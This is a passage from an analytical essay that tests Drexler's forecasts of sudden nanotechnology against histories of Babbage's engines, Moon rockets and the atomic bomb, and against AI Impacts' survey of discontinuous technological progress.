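Drexler has described the pace of change in different ways. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *how and why to read drexler on ai*, he predicted in 1995 that complete assemblers would exist by 2026. If the comment is accurate, that forecast has failed or is about to. The passages that Hanson quotes from *Radical Abundance* give no such deadline, but Drexler wrote in the book of a change as profound as the Industrial Revolution "unfolding at Internet speeds". The notes in *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (Beckstead 2014) are more cautious, recording only that one can argue that such manufacturing will "eventually" be possible.

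Drexler returned to the subject in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, an essay that cites research from 2024. In a version circulated by email as *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, he wrote that the chain of required developments "remains long", starting with engineering systems of proteins and continuing through several more generations of materials and devices. He expected design to be the bottleneck again and the speed of progress to depend on AI.

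This is closer to Hanson's landscape than to a single breakthrough, because each generation of materials and devices could have its own uses. It doesn't imply that Drexler expects the process to take centuries, since many steps can take a short time if AI speeds up each one. Drexler also says in the essay that using the finished technology to expand renewable energy and carbon capture could return the atmosphere to normal within about a decade. That would be very fast for a project of that size, but much slower than copying an assembler in 17 minutes.

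## Babbage's engines, Moon rockets and the atomic bomb

No assembler exists, so nobody can yet check these forecasts. But people worked out computers, Moon rockets and atomic bombs on paper years before anyone built them. Each history shows how complete the early designs were, what the designers lacked, how much later engineers had to change, and how quickly the finished machines affected the world.

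### The Difference Engine

The English mathematician Charles Babbage (1791–1871) wanted to eliminate errors from the printed tables that navigators, bankers and engineers relied on. His Difference Engine would calculate the tables by addition alone. Rojas (2023), in *How Charles Babbage Invented the Computer*, illustrates the method with the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. A machine can therefore produce the next square by adding 2 to the latest gap and adding the result to the latest square. The same method works for any polynomial, and polynomials can approximate many of the functions people needed in tables.

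Babbage built a small model in 1822, and the British government paid for a full-size machine with about 25,000 parts. His chief engineer, Joseph Clement, had made about 12,000 of them when the two men quarrelled over payment in 1833 and the project collapsed. The bill came to £17,470, at a time when a steam locomotive cost about £800 (Swade, *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*). Babbage's son Henry later claimed in *The Analytical Engine* that when the government gave up on the machine, another £500 or so would have completed the calculating part.

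Historians usually blamed Victorian workshops, which they thought could not make parts accurately enough. Doron Swade, a curator at the Science Museum in London, found no evidence from the period for this. To settle the question, the museum set out in 1985 to build Difference Engine No. 2, a simpler machine that Babbage had designed between 1847 and 1849 but never tried to build.

Babbage had left twenty main drawings, which showed how the parts moved but not what to make them from or how accurately, so engineers had to produce fifty new drawings before anyone could manufacture the parts. They also found that Babbage had provided no way to lock the number wheels after an operator set them, and that the mechanism for carrying a 1 into the next column could not work as drawn, because the wheels turned the wrong way. The historian Allan Bromley fixed the carry mechanism by replacing the wrongly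 drawn parts with their mirror images. Neither mistake affected the principle of the machine, but each would have stopped someone who built exactly what Babbage drew.

The museum began with a small test piece. Swade (2000), in *The building of a time machine*, recalled that the piece should have taken one year but took four, partly because of these mistakes and partly because of upheaval at the museum. The engineers ordered parts for the full calculating section in June 1990 and finished assembling it in May 1991. It kept jamming, and they spent another six months tracing the causes. On 29 November 1991 it completed its first full calculation, a table of seventh powers. The printer, with another 4,000 parts, followed in 2002.

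The museum used modern machine tools but kept to the accuracy Clement had achieved, within about two thousandths of an inch. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that accuracy did not limit Babbage, and that politics, economics and personalities mattered as much as technology. Freitas and Merkle take the working engine as proof that his design was sound. That is fair for the principle, but the drawings took years to correct. Although the design was more than 140 years old, building it took nearly eighteen more months, from ordering the parts to the first full calculation.

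By 1991 the engine was a museum exhibit, because electronic computers had long since taken over the work. In Babbage's lifetime, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son who had read about his work, had built a cruder difference engine with a wooden frame, using simple hand tools. They finished it in 1843. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* says they sold two later models, one to an observatory in Albany, New York, and the other to the Registrar-General in London, who used it to calculate actuarial tables. Calculating engines did not suddenly multiply, even though the design worked and at least two institutions were willing to pay for one.

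### The Analytical Engine and the committee of 1878

Babbage's other machine, the Analytical Engine, was much closer to the general tool that Drexler had in mind. Babbage had conceived it by 1834, and it would do any sequence of arithmetic operations its user specified. Its mill would calculate and its store would hold numbers. From about 1836 he planned to control the machine with punched cards like those that set the pattern on a loom. A new problem would then need only new cards. He also designed ahead in a second sense, by writing 27 program fragments for a computer that did not exist.

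But he never settled on a design. Rojas traces six periods of work between 1833 and Babbage's death in 1871, during which the design changed from a ring of parts around a large central wheel to straight racks of gears. The later plans were mostly simpler than the earlier ones, which gave Babbage a reason to keep revising. He made no serious attempt to build the complete machine. The machine in the best-known plan, from 1840, would have stood about 15 feet high.

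In 1878 eight experts reported to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on whether to build Babbage's Analytical Engine. Ptak (2019) reproduces most of the text. The committee did not doubt that a working engine would be useful, and thought it would make possible some calculations then beyond human endurance. But it judged that the design in its present state was "not more than a theoretical possibility". The members could only guess that the machine would cost tens of thousands of pounds, and had even less idea how long it would last. Somebody would first have to spend money on finishing the drawings, and might then discover that the mechanism did not work. With some reluctance, the committee advised against building it.

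They suggested giving up some of the engine's generality instead. One specialised version might multiply better than any machine on sale, and another might solve sets of simultaneous equations, which was slow and expensive to do by hand. Either would have been the computing equivalent of a limited assembler, unable to run most of Babbage's programs.

The committee was right about the drawings, though Freitas and Merkle present its refusal as a missed opportunity. Even the plans for Difference Engine No. 2, which were more complete and described a much simpler machine, contained a carry mechanism that could not work. Henry Babbage replied to the committee in *The Analytical Engine* in 1888 that somebody would one day complete such an engine. Enthusiasts started a project to build one in 2010, and it was still under way in 2023. The 1991 reconstruction showed that one of Babbage's difference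 engines could be built, but nobody has tested the full Analytical Engine.

### Could relays have made a computer in the 1850s?

Freitas and Merkle use Babbage to argue against technological determinism, by which they mean the idea that a new technology arrives on a roughly fixed schedule, whatever people want or do. If that were true, designing an assembler early would be pointless, because the assembler would come only when the tools were ready. They reply that the computer could have come about a century earlier than it did.

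Freitas and Merkle argue that Babbage and everyone else overlooked the relay, a switch that an electromagnet opens or closes. According to *The relay* (2017), five inventors came up with it independently in the 1830s. Telegraph companies used relays widely in the 1840s. One relay can control another, which a computer needs its switches to do. In 1941 the German engineer Konrad Zuse finished the Z3, a programmable computer with about 2,600 relays. Freitas and Merkle conclude that a systematic search through possible designs could have brought forward "the stored program digital computer" by almost a century.

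Neither the Analytical Engine nor the Z3 was designed as a stored-program computer. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so it can fetch any instruction quickly and even change its own program. The Analytical Engine would have read its program from cards one at a time (Rojas, 2023, *The First Computer Program*), and the Z3 read its program from perforated film (Rojas, 2026, *The Reconstructions of Konrad Zuse's Z3 Computer*). The Z3's memory held 64 numbers, too few to leave room for a useful program. Storing the program required a large, fast memory, which relays could not provide cheaply. Alan Turing described the stored-program principle in 1936, and the first electronic machine to use it ran in Manchester in 1948. At best, the argument shows that someone could have built a computer with an external program in the 1850s.

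Even an external-program machine would have been much smaller than the one Babbage wanted. The Z3 used one relay for each of its 1,408 bits of memory, while Freitas and Merkle put the Analytical Engine's store at about 175,000 bits, roughly 124 times as many.

Reliability is harder to judge. Suppose each multiplication makes a thousand relays switch and takes three seconds, as it did on the Z3. If one switching in a million fails, the machine makes an error about every fifty minutes, and if one in a hundred thousand fails, about every five minutes. A telegraph clerk who received a garbled word could ask for it again, but a computer without built-in checks would carry the error through the rest of the calculation. The reconstructions of the Z3 that Rojas describes all use relays newer than the originals, so they don't show how relays of the 1850s would have performed. Someone could test this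 fairly cheaply by building an adding circuit from copies of early telegraph relays and running it for a month.

Relays also improved greatly in the meantime. Telephone engineers made them smaller and developed many specialised kinds, according to *Lost Generation: The Relay Computers* (2017). *The Design Principles of Konrad Zuse's Mechanical Computers* (2016) reports that relays were still so expensive in the 1940s that Zuse went back to mechanical memory for his next computer, the Z4.

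The best evidence for Freitas and Merkle is the work of Leonardo Torres y Quevedo, a successful Spanish inventor of airships and radio controls who knew about the Analytical Engine and took it as a challenge. In 1913 he published a design for an electromechanical machine to calculate *a*(*y* − *z*)² for successive sets of numbers, controlled by a program on a rotating cylinder. In 1920 he demonstrated a working calculator that took typed commands and typed out the answers. Randell (1982), in *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer*, judges that Torres could have built a general-purpose computer more than twenty years early if he had had the need, the motivation and the money.

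Torres also undermines their claim that people forgot Babbage's proposals, as do two other inventors Randell studied. Percy Ludgate, an Irish accountant, designed a portable analytical engine in his spare time and published a description in 1909, but never tried to build it. Vannevar Bush, an engineer at MIT, discussed in 1936 how to connect IBM's punched-card machines into something close to what Babbage had wanted. All three understood the idea, so ignorance cannot explain why nobody built a full-scale machine.

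Several people then built relay machines within a few years of one another. The Computer History Museum lists the adder George Stibitz made on his kitchen table in 1937, a Bell Labs calculator from 1939, Zuse's machines, and the Harvard Mark I of 1944, which had 3,500 relays. If the timing had been luck, we would not expect so many machines in seven years. By then, telephone companies had made good relays a standard product, and scientists, businesses and armies had far more calculating to do than in Babbage's day.

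A relay computer therefore looks possible by about 1920, but the case for the 1850s depends on components that nobody has tested for this use. A delay of twenty years is still long enough to count against strict technological determinism. In his foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky similarly wrote that people who could foresee a technology in detail could probably build it much sooner, "given the will to do so".

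Babbage's detailed designs played little part when computers arrived, which matters more for the argument about sudden arrival. Zuse worked without knowing about them. Howard Aiken, who designed the Mark I, knew of Babbage but used relays and IBM equipment instead of Babbage's columns of gears. Electronic machines overtook the relay computers within a few years. Babbage's drawings had become obsolete before anybody had a use for them, although the general idea of a programmable machine lasted for a century.

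### Rockets to the Moon

With rockets, the theory was sound from the start. Tsiolkovsky's calculation of 1903 rests on an equation that engineers still use. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket's final speed is

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

To escape the Earth, a rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second. If its exhaust leaves at 2.4 kilometres a second, the rocket must start out about 106 times as heavy as it finishes. Engines burning hydrogen and oxygen can reach an exhaust speed of 4.2 kilometres a second, which cuts that ratio to about 14. The rocket equation shows why Tsiolkovsky chose hydrogen and why rockets drop their empty stages, but not how to burn hydrogen without wrecking the engine. The launcher that put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 burned kerosene, and no hydrogen-fuelled stage flew successfully until 1963.

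The American physicist Robert Goddard went further by firing small powder rockets and measuring exhaust speeds of about 2.4 kilometres a second. In a 1919 paper he calculated that a rocket could carry enough flash powder to the Moon for astronomers to see it go off. He wrote that the work involved many experimental difficulties, but that they "depend upon nothing that is really impossible". He thought the main questions were settled and only some preliminary experiments remained before a rocket could take instruments to any height. Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926. It rose about 12 metres, and none of his rockets climbed higher than about 3 kilometres.

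In 1939 the British Interplanetary Society, a group of enthusiasts, published plans for a whole mission, in which a ship would take three people to the Moon and back. The ship had several stages and landing legs, as Apollo later did, but its designers wanted to power it with more than two thousand small solid-fuel rockets. Freitas and Merkle argue that Goddard's paper and the designs of the 1930s and 1940s showed that a Moon rocket was plausible, and so gave decision-makers enough confidence to proceed once they had the political will and the money in the early 1960s.

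The records of the decision suggest that prewar designs influenced it more indirectly. President Kennedy asked for options in April 1961, a week after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun answered that the United States had an excellent chance of landing people on the Moon first, because a landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had, and both countries would have to develop one. His argument depended on the rockets of 1961, not on prewar designs. The early work mattered mainly because it had drawn engineers such as von Braun to rocketry. As a teenager, he had read a 1923 book on space travel by Hermann Oberth, and he joined a Berlin rocket club soon afterwards.

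The engineers then spent decades making engines work. Von Braun's team first flew the V-2 missile successfully in 1942, with a thrust of about 25 tonnes. The first stage of the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, had five F-1 engines that produced more than a hundred times as much in total. In June 1962, pressure waves built up in the burning fuel of an F-1 and destroyed the engine on the test stand. Nobody could calculate how to prevent this, so engineers tried one arrangement of fuel injectors after another in about 2,000 full-size firings. They also set off small explosive charges inside running engines to check whether the waves would die away.

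The Soviet Union had the same theory and a lead in launchers. To save time and money, its engineers never test-fired the complete first stage of their Moon rocket, the N1, on the ground. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. Knowing that a rocket could reach the Moon did not help much with building and testing one.

Freitas and Merkle say that the effort to reach the Moon could probably have begun decades earlier. That is plausible, but beginning in 1930 would not have meant landing in 1940. Much of the progress between the 1930s and 1969 came from military programmes that developed large engines, guidance systems and small computers for missiles. A civilian Moon project would have had to pay for all of these itself. Freitas and Merkle are more persuasive when they argue that an available technology need not be used. Astronauts landed on the Moon six times between July 1969 and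 December 1972, and then the landings stopped, although engineers knew how to carry them out.

The burst that Drexler's argument predicts did follow an earlier and more general tool, the rocket that could reach orbit. In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio signals through satellites that stay above one spot on the Earth. A 1946 study for the US Air Force discussed satellites for observing weather, among other uses. The first satellite flew in October 1957. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched its first weather, navigation and spy satellites, and by 1963 a satellite in the kind of orbit Clarke had described was relaying signals. Several products that had already been proposed therefore arrived within about six years of the first orbital launch.

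The satellites of the 1960s still needed a lot of new design. Clarke had imagined space stations with crews, but the satellites were small automatic machines that relied on transistors, which nobody had invented when he wrote. Ideas about how to use rockets lasted better than ideas about how to build satellites.

### The atomic bomb

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If atoms of some element released more neutrons than they absorbed when they split, each split could cause several others. He applied for patents in 1934, and later persuaded the British Admiralty to keep one of them secret. But he did not know which element would do this, so he did not yet have a design. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms split. Within a few months, physicists in France and the United States had shown that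 the split atoms release more neutrons.

In March 1940 most physicists still thought that a bomb would need tons of uranium, too much for an aircraft to carry. That month Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working at the University of Birmingham, concluded in a short memorandum that a small amount of the rare form uranium-235 would be enough if somebody separated it out. Their estimate of the amount was much too low, but an aircraft could still carry the correct amount, so their conclusion was still right. Drexler recommended this kind of reasoning, which leaves wide margins for error.

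In 1940 nobody had separated more than a trace of uranium-235 or identified plutonium, the other material that turned out to be suitable for a bomb. The Manhattan Project, which began in 1942, cost about $2 billion. More than four-fifths of that went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the two materials, and about 4% went on the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs. Theory and design were ready before the materials because the materials took far more work.

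When the first large reactor at Hanford started up in September 1944, it shut down within a day or so because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons, which the physicists had not expected. But engineers from the chemical company DuPont had insisted on leaving space for about a third more fuel than the physicists asked for. This safety margin saved months, because the extra fuel was enough to keep the reactor running.

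The plutonium bomb had no such margin. Los Alamos had planned to use a gun-type design for both uranium and plutonium, and based its plans for plutonium on tiny samples made in cyclotrons. The first plutonium from a reactor reached the laboratory in the spring of 1944. Emilio Segrè's group found that it gave off far more stray neutrons than the earlier samples, which would have started the chain reaction too soon and wasted most of the material. In July 1944 the laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun, and within weeks it reorganised around implosion, a much harder method.

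The scientists were unsure enough of the new method to test it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. They trusted the uranium bomb without a full test, and they had too little uranium-235 to spare for one. The United States dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. The kind of design that was reliable with uranium was useless with plutonium because of a property that nobody could measure until factory-made plutonium existed. Designers working ahead of the assembler would face the same risk with any property they could not measure until assemblers existed.

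The atomic bomb is the closest of the three histories to Drexler's scenario. The designs were ready when the material arrived, so the bombs were used within weeks. They released far more explosive energy for their weight than earlier bombs, and secrecy made them a complete surprise to the public. People on the project were much less surprised, since they had watched the plants being built for more than two years.

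Even so, bomb production remained slow. The United States had only about nine bombs at the end of 1946 and thirteen at the end of 1947, because it still lacked material and trained staff. Other uses of nuclear energy that physicists had discussed by 1940 took longer. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954, and the first nuclear submarine put to sea in January 1955. Having uranium was not enough to bring about power stations, because they also had to run safely for years and compete with coal.

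The bomb is also a poor example of technological determinism. German physicists knew about fission as early as anyone, but in 1942 their government decided against an industrial effort, and Germany never built even a working reactor. If the American government had made the same choice, the first bomb would have come later, perhaps by many years.

### The cases compared

| Case | Design lead | Missing input | Redesign | Speed of arrival |
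|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference Engine No. 2 | 142 years, 1849 to 1991 | Money and manufacturing drawings | Carry mechanism, locks, fifty new drawings | Nearly 18 months from ordering parts to first full calculation |
| Programmable computer | 107 years, 1834 to 1941 | A finished design, money, and later good cheap relays | Almost everything except the basic idea | Several relay machines in seven years, then electronic ones |
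| Moon landing | 50 years, 1919 to 1969 | Large engines, guidance, public money | Fuel, engines and most of the spacecraft | Eight years from Kennedy's decision, then six landings |
| Atomic bomb | Five years, 1940 to 1945 | Uranium-235 and plutonium | Plutonium bomb redesigned in 1944 | Three weeks from first test to first use, then slow production |

Of the three, the atomic bomb had the shortest gap between design and construction, and it arrived the fastest. Its designers worked alongside the people making the fissile material and could change their plans as soon as they had a sample to measure. Babbage's designs went unbuilt the longest and had the least effect.

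These cases are famous, so they cannot show how often design-ahead leads to a sudden arrival. Many other inventors must have left designs that nobody built or wrote about, and many technologies arrived without earlier designs. Estimating how often technologies arrive abruptly would require a list of cases chosen by someone who did not know how each turned out.

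## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, looked for sudden progress in a much wider range of technologies, hoping to find a baseline for judging whether AI might improve abruptly. Its researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a reward for good ones, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They collected about ninety suggestions, then looked for records of past performance and dropped many suggestions for lack of data.

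AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis. The researchers found 63 events that put some measure of progress at least ten years ahead of its earlier trend. Katja Grace, who led the update, sorts these events by how clear the jump was. In Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, ten events clearly contributed more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Five more, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, clearly contributed between ten and a hundred years. The remaining 48 departed from trends so short, patchy or erratic that a jump was not very surprising. (Grace gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another.)

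### Measuring a jump in years

To measure a jump, the researchers worked out how many years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. Superconductors provide a simple example. These are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, and a higher working temperature makes them easier to use. The first one, mercury, worked below 4.2 kelvin in 1911. By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin, so it had risen by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a ceramic called YBCO reached 93 kelvin. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, this was a jump of 140 years:

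(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

The size of YBCO's jump depends on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. AI Impacts treated the record superconducting temperature as rising by a fixed number of degrees each year. If it had instead risen by a fixed percentage, the growth from 4.2 to 35 kelvin would have been about 2.8% a year. At that rate, going from 35 to 93 kelvin takes about 35 years, so the jump would be 34 years and YBCO would no longer be among the ten largest jumps.

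AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* notes that a technology does not count as having jumped if it makes no progress for a century and then catches up to where people expected it to be by then. Someone who lived through the change might still call it sudden. A field that made no progress until the tool needed to build its designs became available could therefore produce a burst of products that this method would miss.

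### Explosives before and after 1945

The atomic bomb produced one of the largest jumps in the survey. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. In 1945 the Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT, and by 1960 the best weapons were about five million times as powerful.

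Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from half the power of TNT to nearly twice its power, doubling about once every 500 years. At that rate, reaching 4,500 times the power of TNT would have taken about eleven more doublings, or roughly 5,600 years. With fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress, and at more than 3,000 under two other assumptions about the earlier trend. These figures slightly understate the change, because the researchers counted the weight of the whole atomic bomb but only the explosive in ordinary bombs.

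The same researchers found no clear jump in the energy that a dollar could buy. All the figures below are in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost of energy equal to one ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| First nine atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |

The cost data are much weaker than the energy data. The price of one more atomic bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission tells an admiral that his bomb cost about $25 million. The figures for ordinary explosives leave out the casing and other parts of the bomb, so atomic bombs may have compared better than the table suggests. The researchers also had no long record of prices from which to calculate a trend. Still, the figures show no change in cost comparable to the change in energy per kilogram.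 Weight mattered more than cost to the air force, because a bomb light enough for one aircraft could now destroy a city.

The jump was large because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Its timing depended heavily on money. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that the United States spent the equivalent of roughly 1% of a year's national income on the bomb within a few years of physicists deciding it was plausible. It suggests that the prospect of a large jump may have attracted the money, because spending a little every year would have achieved nothing. A similarly concentrated project could also make an assembler arrive suddenly.

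### How the choice of metric changes the answer

In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, an iron ship with about six times the capacity of the largest warships. AI Impacts had no long record of civilian ships, so its *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest ships, whose capacity had been growing by a little over 0.4% a year. It calculates that the jump was equal to 416 years of growth at that rate.

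However, the navy's ships had grown by a rising percentage each year, along a curve that would have reached infinity in about 1869. No shipyard could have followed that curve for much longer, but it fits the earlier data well. If the curve had continued, ships of any size would have arrived within eleven years, so the *Great Eastern* was only eleven years early by that measure. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere measured ships by length instead and found that others took 41 years to catch up.

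The ship was far ahead of others in size, but it was no advance commercially because customers had little use for a ship that large. Brunel meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to go. Its owners never filled the holds, ran it at a loss for years, and sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables.

Aircraft show how steady progress on one measure can produce a jump in another. AI Impacts found that the air speed record jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend only once between 1903 and 1976, in 1956. Yet the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped 351 years ahead in 1919, when two British airmen made the first non-stop flight in a modified bomber. Aeroplanes had been faster than ships for years but could not fly far enough to compete. Once their range reached about 1,600 miles, the Atlantic record reflected all the speed they had gained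 since 1903.

The intercontinental missile also jumped ahead of its trend in 1957. Grace explains that an unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so no slower missile could have come first. Someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

These are real examples of thresholds, but each involved only one machine, whereas Drexler's burst requires many waiting designs to share a threshold.

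The first transatlantic telegraph, also in 1858, was far ahead of the trend only for short messages. For a message of 140 characters, it was 2,085 years ahead of the trend set by ships. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea. The cable stopped working within about a month. When AI Impacts measured how much information people could send and how far, it found no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015.

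Of the 88 jumps of ten years or more, 73 were in the 16 trends, out of 38, that measured one feature of a product, such as a ship's size, rather than how well it did its job. (One event can cause jumps in several trends.) Six trends measured roughly how well a product did its main job, and they contained only two jumps, both of less than 100 years. Another three measured overall value, taking costs into account, and contained none, though Grace warns that such trends are hard to measure. If assemblers followed this pattern, diamond fibre might be far stronger than earlier materials while the cost of a finished bridge changed much less.

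An invention can also do a great deal of good without a jump. Treating syphilis was one of penicillin's main early uses, but AI Impacts found no sudden drop below the trend in American deaths from the disease. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors widely used penicillin. They already had an effective drug, and penicillin's main advantage may have been that it was much less unpleasant to take.

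### Did the ten largest jumps begin with waiting designs?

AI Impacts did not investigate whether these technologies were designed before the tools to build them existed, so the last column of the table is this report's interpretation. It relies mainly on Grace's short accounts and on the fuller history of the bomb in the previous section.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead | Did a worked-out design wait for a tool? |
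|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Unknown |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | No. Builders already made iron ships |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of short messages | 2,085 | Unknown |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of short messages | 1,335 | No. It waited mainly for money |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Unknown |
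| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | No. The airmen adapted a wartime bomber |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Unknown |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per kilogram | About 7,000 | Yes, for uranium-235 and plutonium |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 | Unknown. The theory was old, but theory is not a design |
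| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Working temperature | 140 | No. Theory seemed to rule it out |

Only the atomic bomb clearly fits the design-ahead pattern, and even its scientists had to abandon their first plutonium design. Four cases do not fit, and the other five are ambiguous. The superconductor is almost the opposite of design-ahead. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductors much above 30 kelvin, and the breakthrough came when two researchers switched from metal alloys to ceramics.

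The second Atlantic telegraph is closer to Babbage's experience than to Drexler's scenario. After the first cable failed, the businessman Cyrus Field could not raise enough money for another attempt until 1864. A cable laid the next year broke in mid-ocean. In 1866 a complete cable reached the shore, and operators were sending messages in less than a day. Customers saw a sudden change, but it came after eight years of delay, mainly for lack of money.

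These ten cases cannot show whether design-ahead makes a jump more likely. Even if all ten technologies had been designed before they could be built, thousands of others designed that way might have arrived gradually. To find out, someone would need to compare a list of technologies designed in advance, including unremarkable ones, with a similar list of technologies that were not.

### What usually happens around a major advance

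Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts survey, looked for regularities in its cases. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes four:

- The first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use.
- It then improves very quickly.
- Less famous advances usually come shortly before the famous one.
- Experts disagree about what will work until somebody makes it work.

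The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first equipment for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save the first patient. Korzekwa thinks first versions perform poorly because the easiest way to reach a milestone is to improve one quality and neglect the rest. The airmen who flew across the Atlantic in 1919, for example, needed range but did not need to carry bombs. The first assembler might likewise be slow, unreliable and limited to a few reactions, in which case most of the designs that require an assembler could not be built until a better one was developed.

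They might not have to wait long if the second pattern holds. From 1800 to 1945, the brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years. After the laser was invented in 1960, the doubling time averaged six months for more than fifteen years. Doctors performed successful laser eye surgery within eighteen months of the invention. Grace noticed that fifteen of the survey's 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Computer hardware is an exception, since it improved smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology.

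A famous advance can look less abrupt when compared with the advances that came before it. The laser followed electric discharge lamps and an explosive flash of argon gas that scientists developed during the Manhattan Project, and it was a much smaller jump from those than from ordinary lamps. Hanson expects something similar in nanotechnology, with intermediate tools making the assembler a smaller jump.

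Korzekwa's last pattern casts doubt on the premise that engineers can make sound designs in advance. The engineers of the first Atlantic telegraph disagreed about how signals travel along very long cables, and this disagreement eventually led to the cable's failure. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists' predictions of its power varied widely, and some expected it to fail completely. A stock of assembler designs would probably include many that competent people wrongly expected to work. But Korzekwa thinks these groups mostly agreed on the outlines of the problem and knew what they did not know, which would help designers prepare alternatives.

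He did not test the patterns statistically, and he thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. The atomic bomb is an exception to the first pattern, because it was a usable weapon from the start.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that anyone can find such patterns by choosing the right technology, period and measurement. The history of the steam engine, for instance, could begin with Thomas Newcomen's pump in the eighteenth century or with steam-powered devices in antiquity, and that choice affects how poor the first version looks. The reader thought physics would be more informative. Before 1945, someone could have estimated the energy a nuclear weapon would release from measurements of atomic masses, but not from the slow improvement of chemical explosives.

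Korzekwa answered that he was describing what usually happens, not a law, and that cost explains the exception. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb cost roughly a billion dollars, so nobody was going to use it up on a crude device just to prove the principle. Lasers were cheap enough that researchers could build a useless one first.

The objection is strongest against the pattern about earlier advances, since a determined historian can nearly always find some. It is weaker against the claim that first versions are poor, because the atomic bomb is a counterexample. In 1939, people could work out from physics how large a jump was possible, but not whether a government would pay for it within six years. Drexler's calculations likewise can't show whether or when anyone will pay for the work.

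### How likely is a jump in any one technology?

In the AI Impacts survey, 32% of trends clearly jumped more than a century ahead at least once. The group calls this a loose upper bound for similar trends, because it searched for abrupt cases. On average, each trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump per year, or about 5% over fifty years. Though rare, these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

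The data are rough, and judging whether a jump is clear takes some guesswork. Grace would not be surprised if further work added or removed one or two clear jumps, but would be surprised by a change of more than three. Most of the jumps happened after 1800, which may only mean that better records survive from that period.

To avoid the bias towards abrupt cases, the LessWrong essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* starts with 50 technologies, such as candles, condoms and roller coasters, that its author considered a random enough sample. The author judged that 12 (24%) had probably or possibly had a big jump. If a more careful investigation confirmed a third of those, 4 of the 50 (8%) would have had a jump as large and clear as the ones on AI Impacts' list. One reply suggested that even this might be too high, because AI Impacts had discarded candidates at several stages while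 making its list.

Individual judgements in the sample are also open to dispute. The author first explained the jump in European printing by saying that the Chinese had already invented printing and that it worked much better with a small alphabet, which would have made it a good example of a technology waiting for the right conditions. The author marked this explanation as probably wrong after a reader pointed out that European printers had almost certainly had no contact with Chinese ones and had developed a different method.

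The 24% figure became part of an argument about gradualism, the view that technologies usually improve in small steps. In a 2021 conversation about gradualism, mainly in AI, people had repeatedly mentioned a chance of about 5% for a big jump. The essay's author replied that history suggested a much higher number. One participant accepted 24% as reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but thought the chance at one particular moment was far lower. For example, if a field has a 24% chance of one big jump, equally likely to fall in any of ten stages, the chance for each stage is 2.4%. Drexler's argument needs the jump to come at one particular stage, when assemblers start to work.

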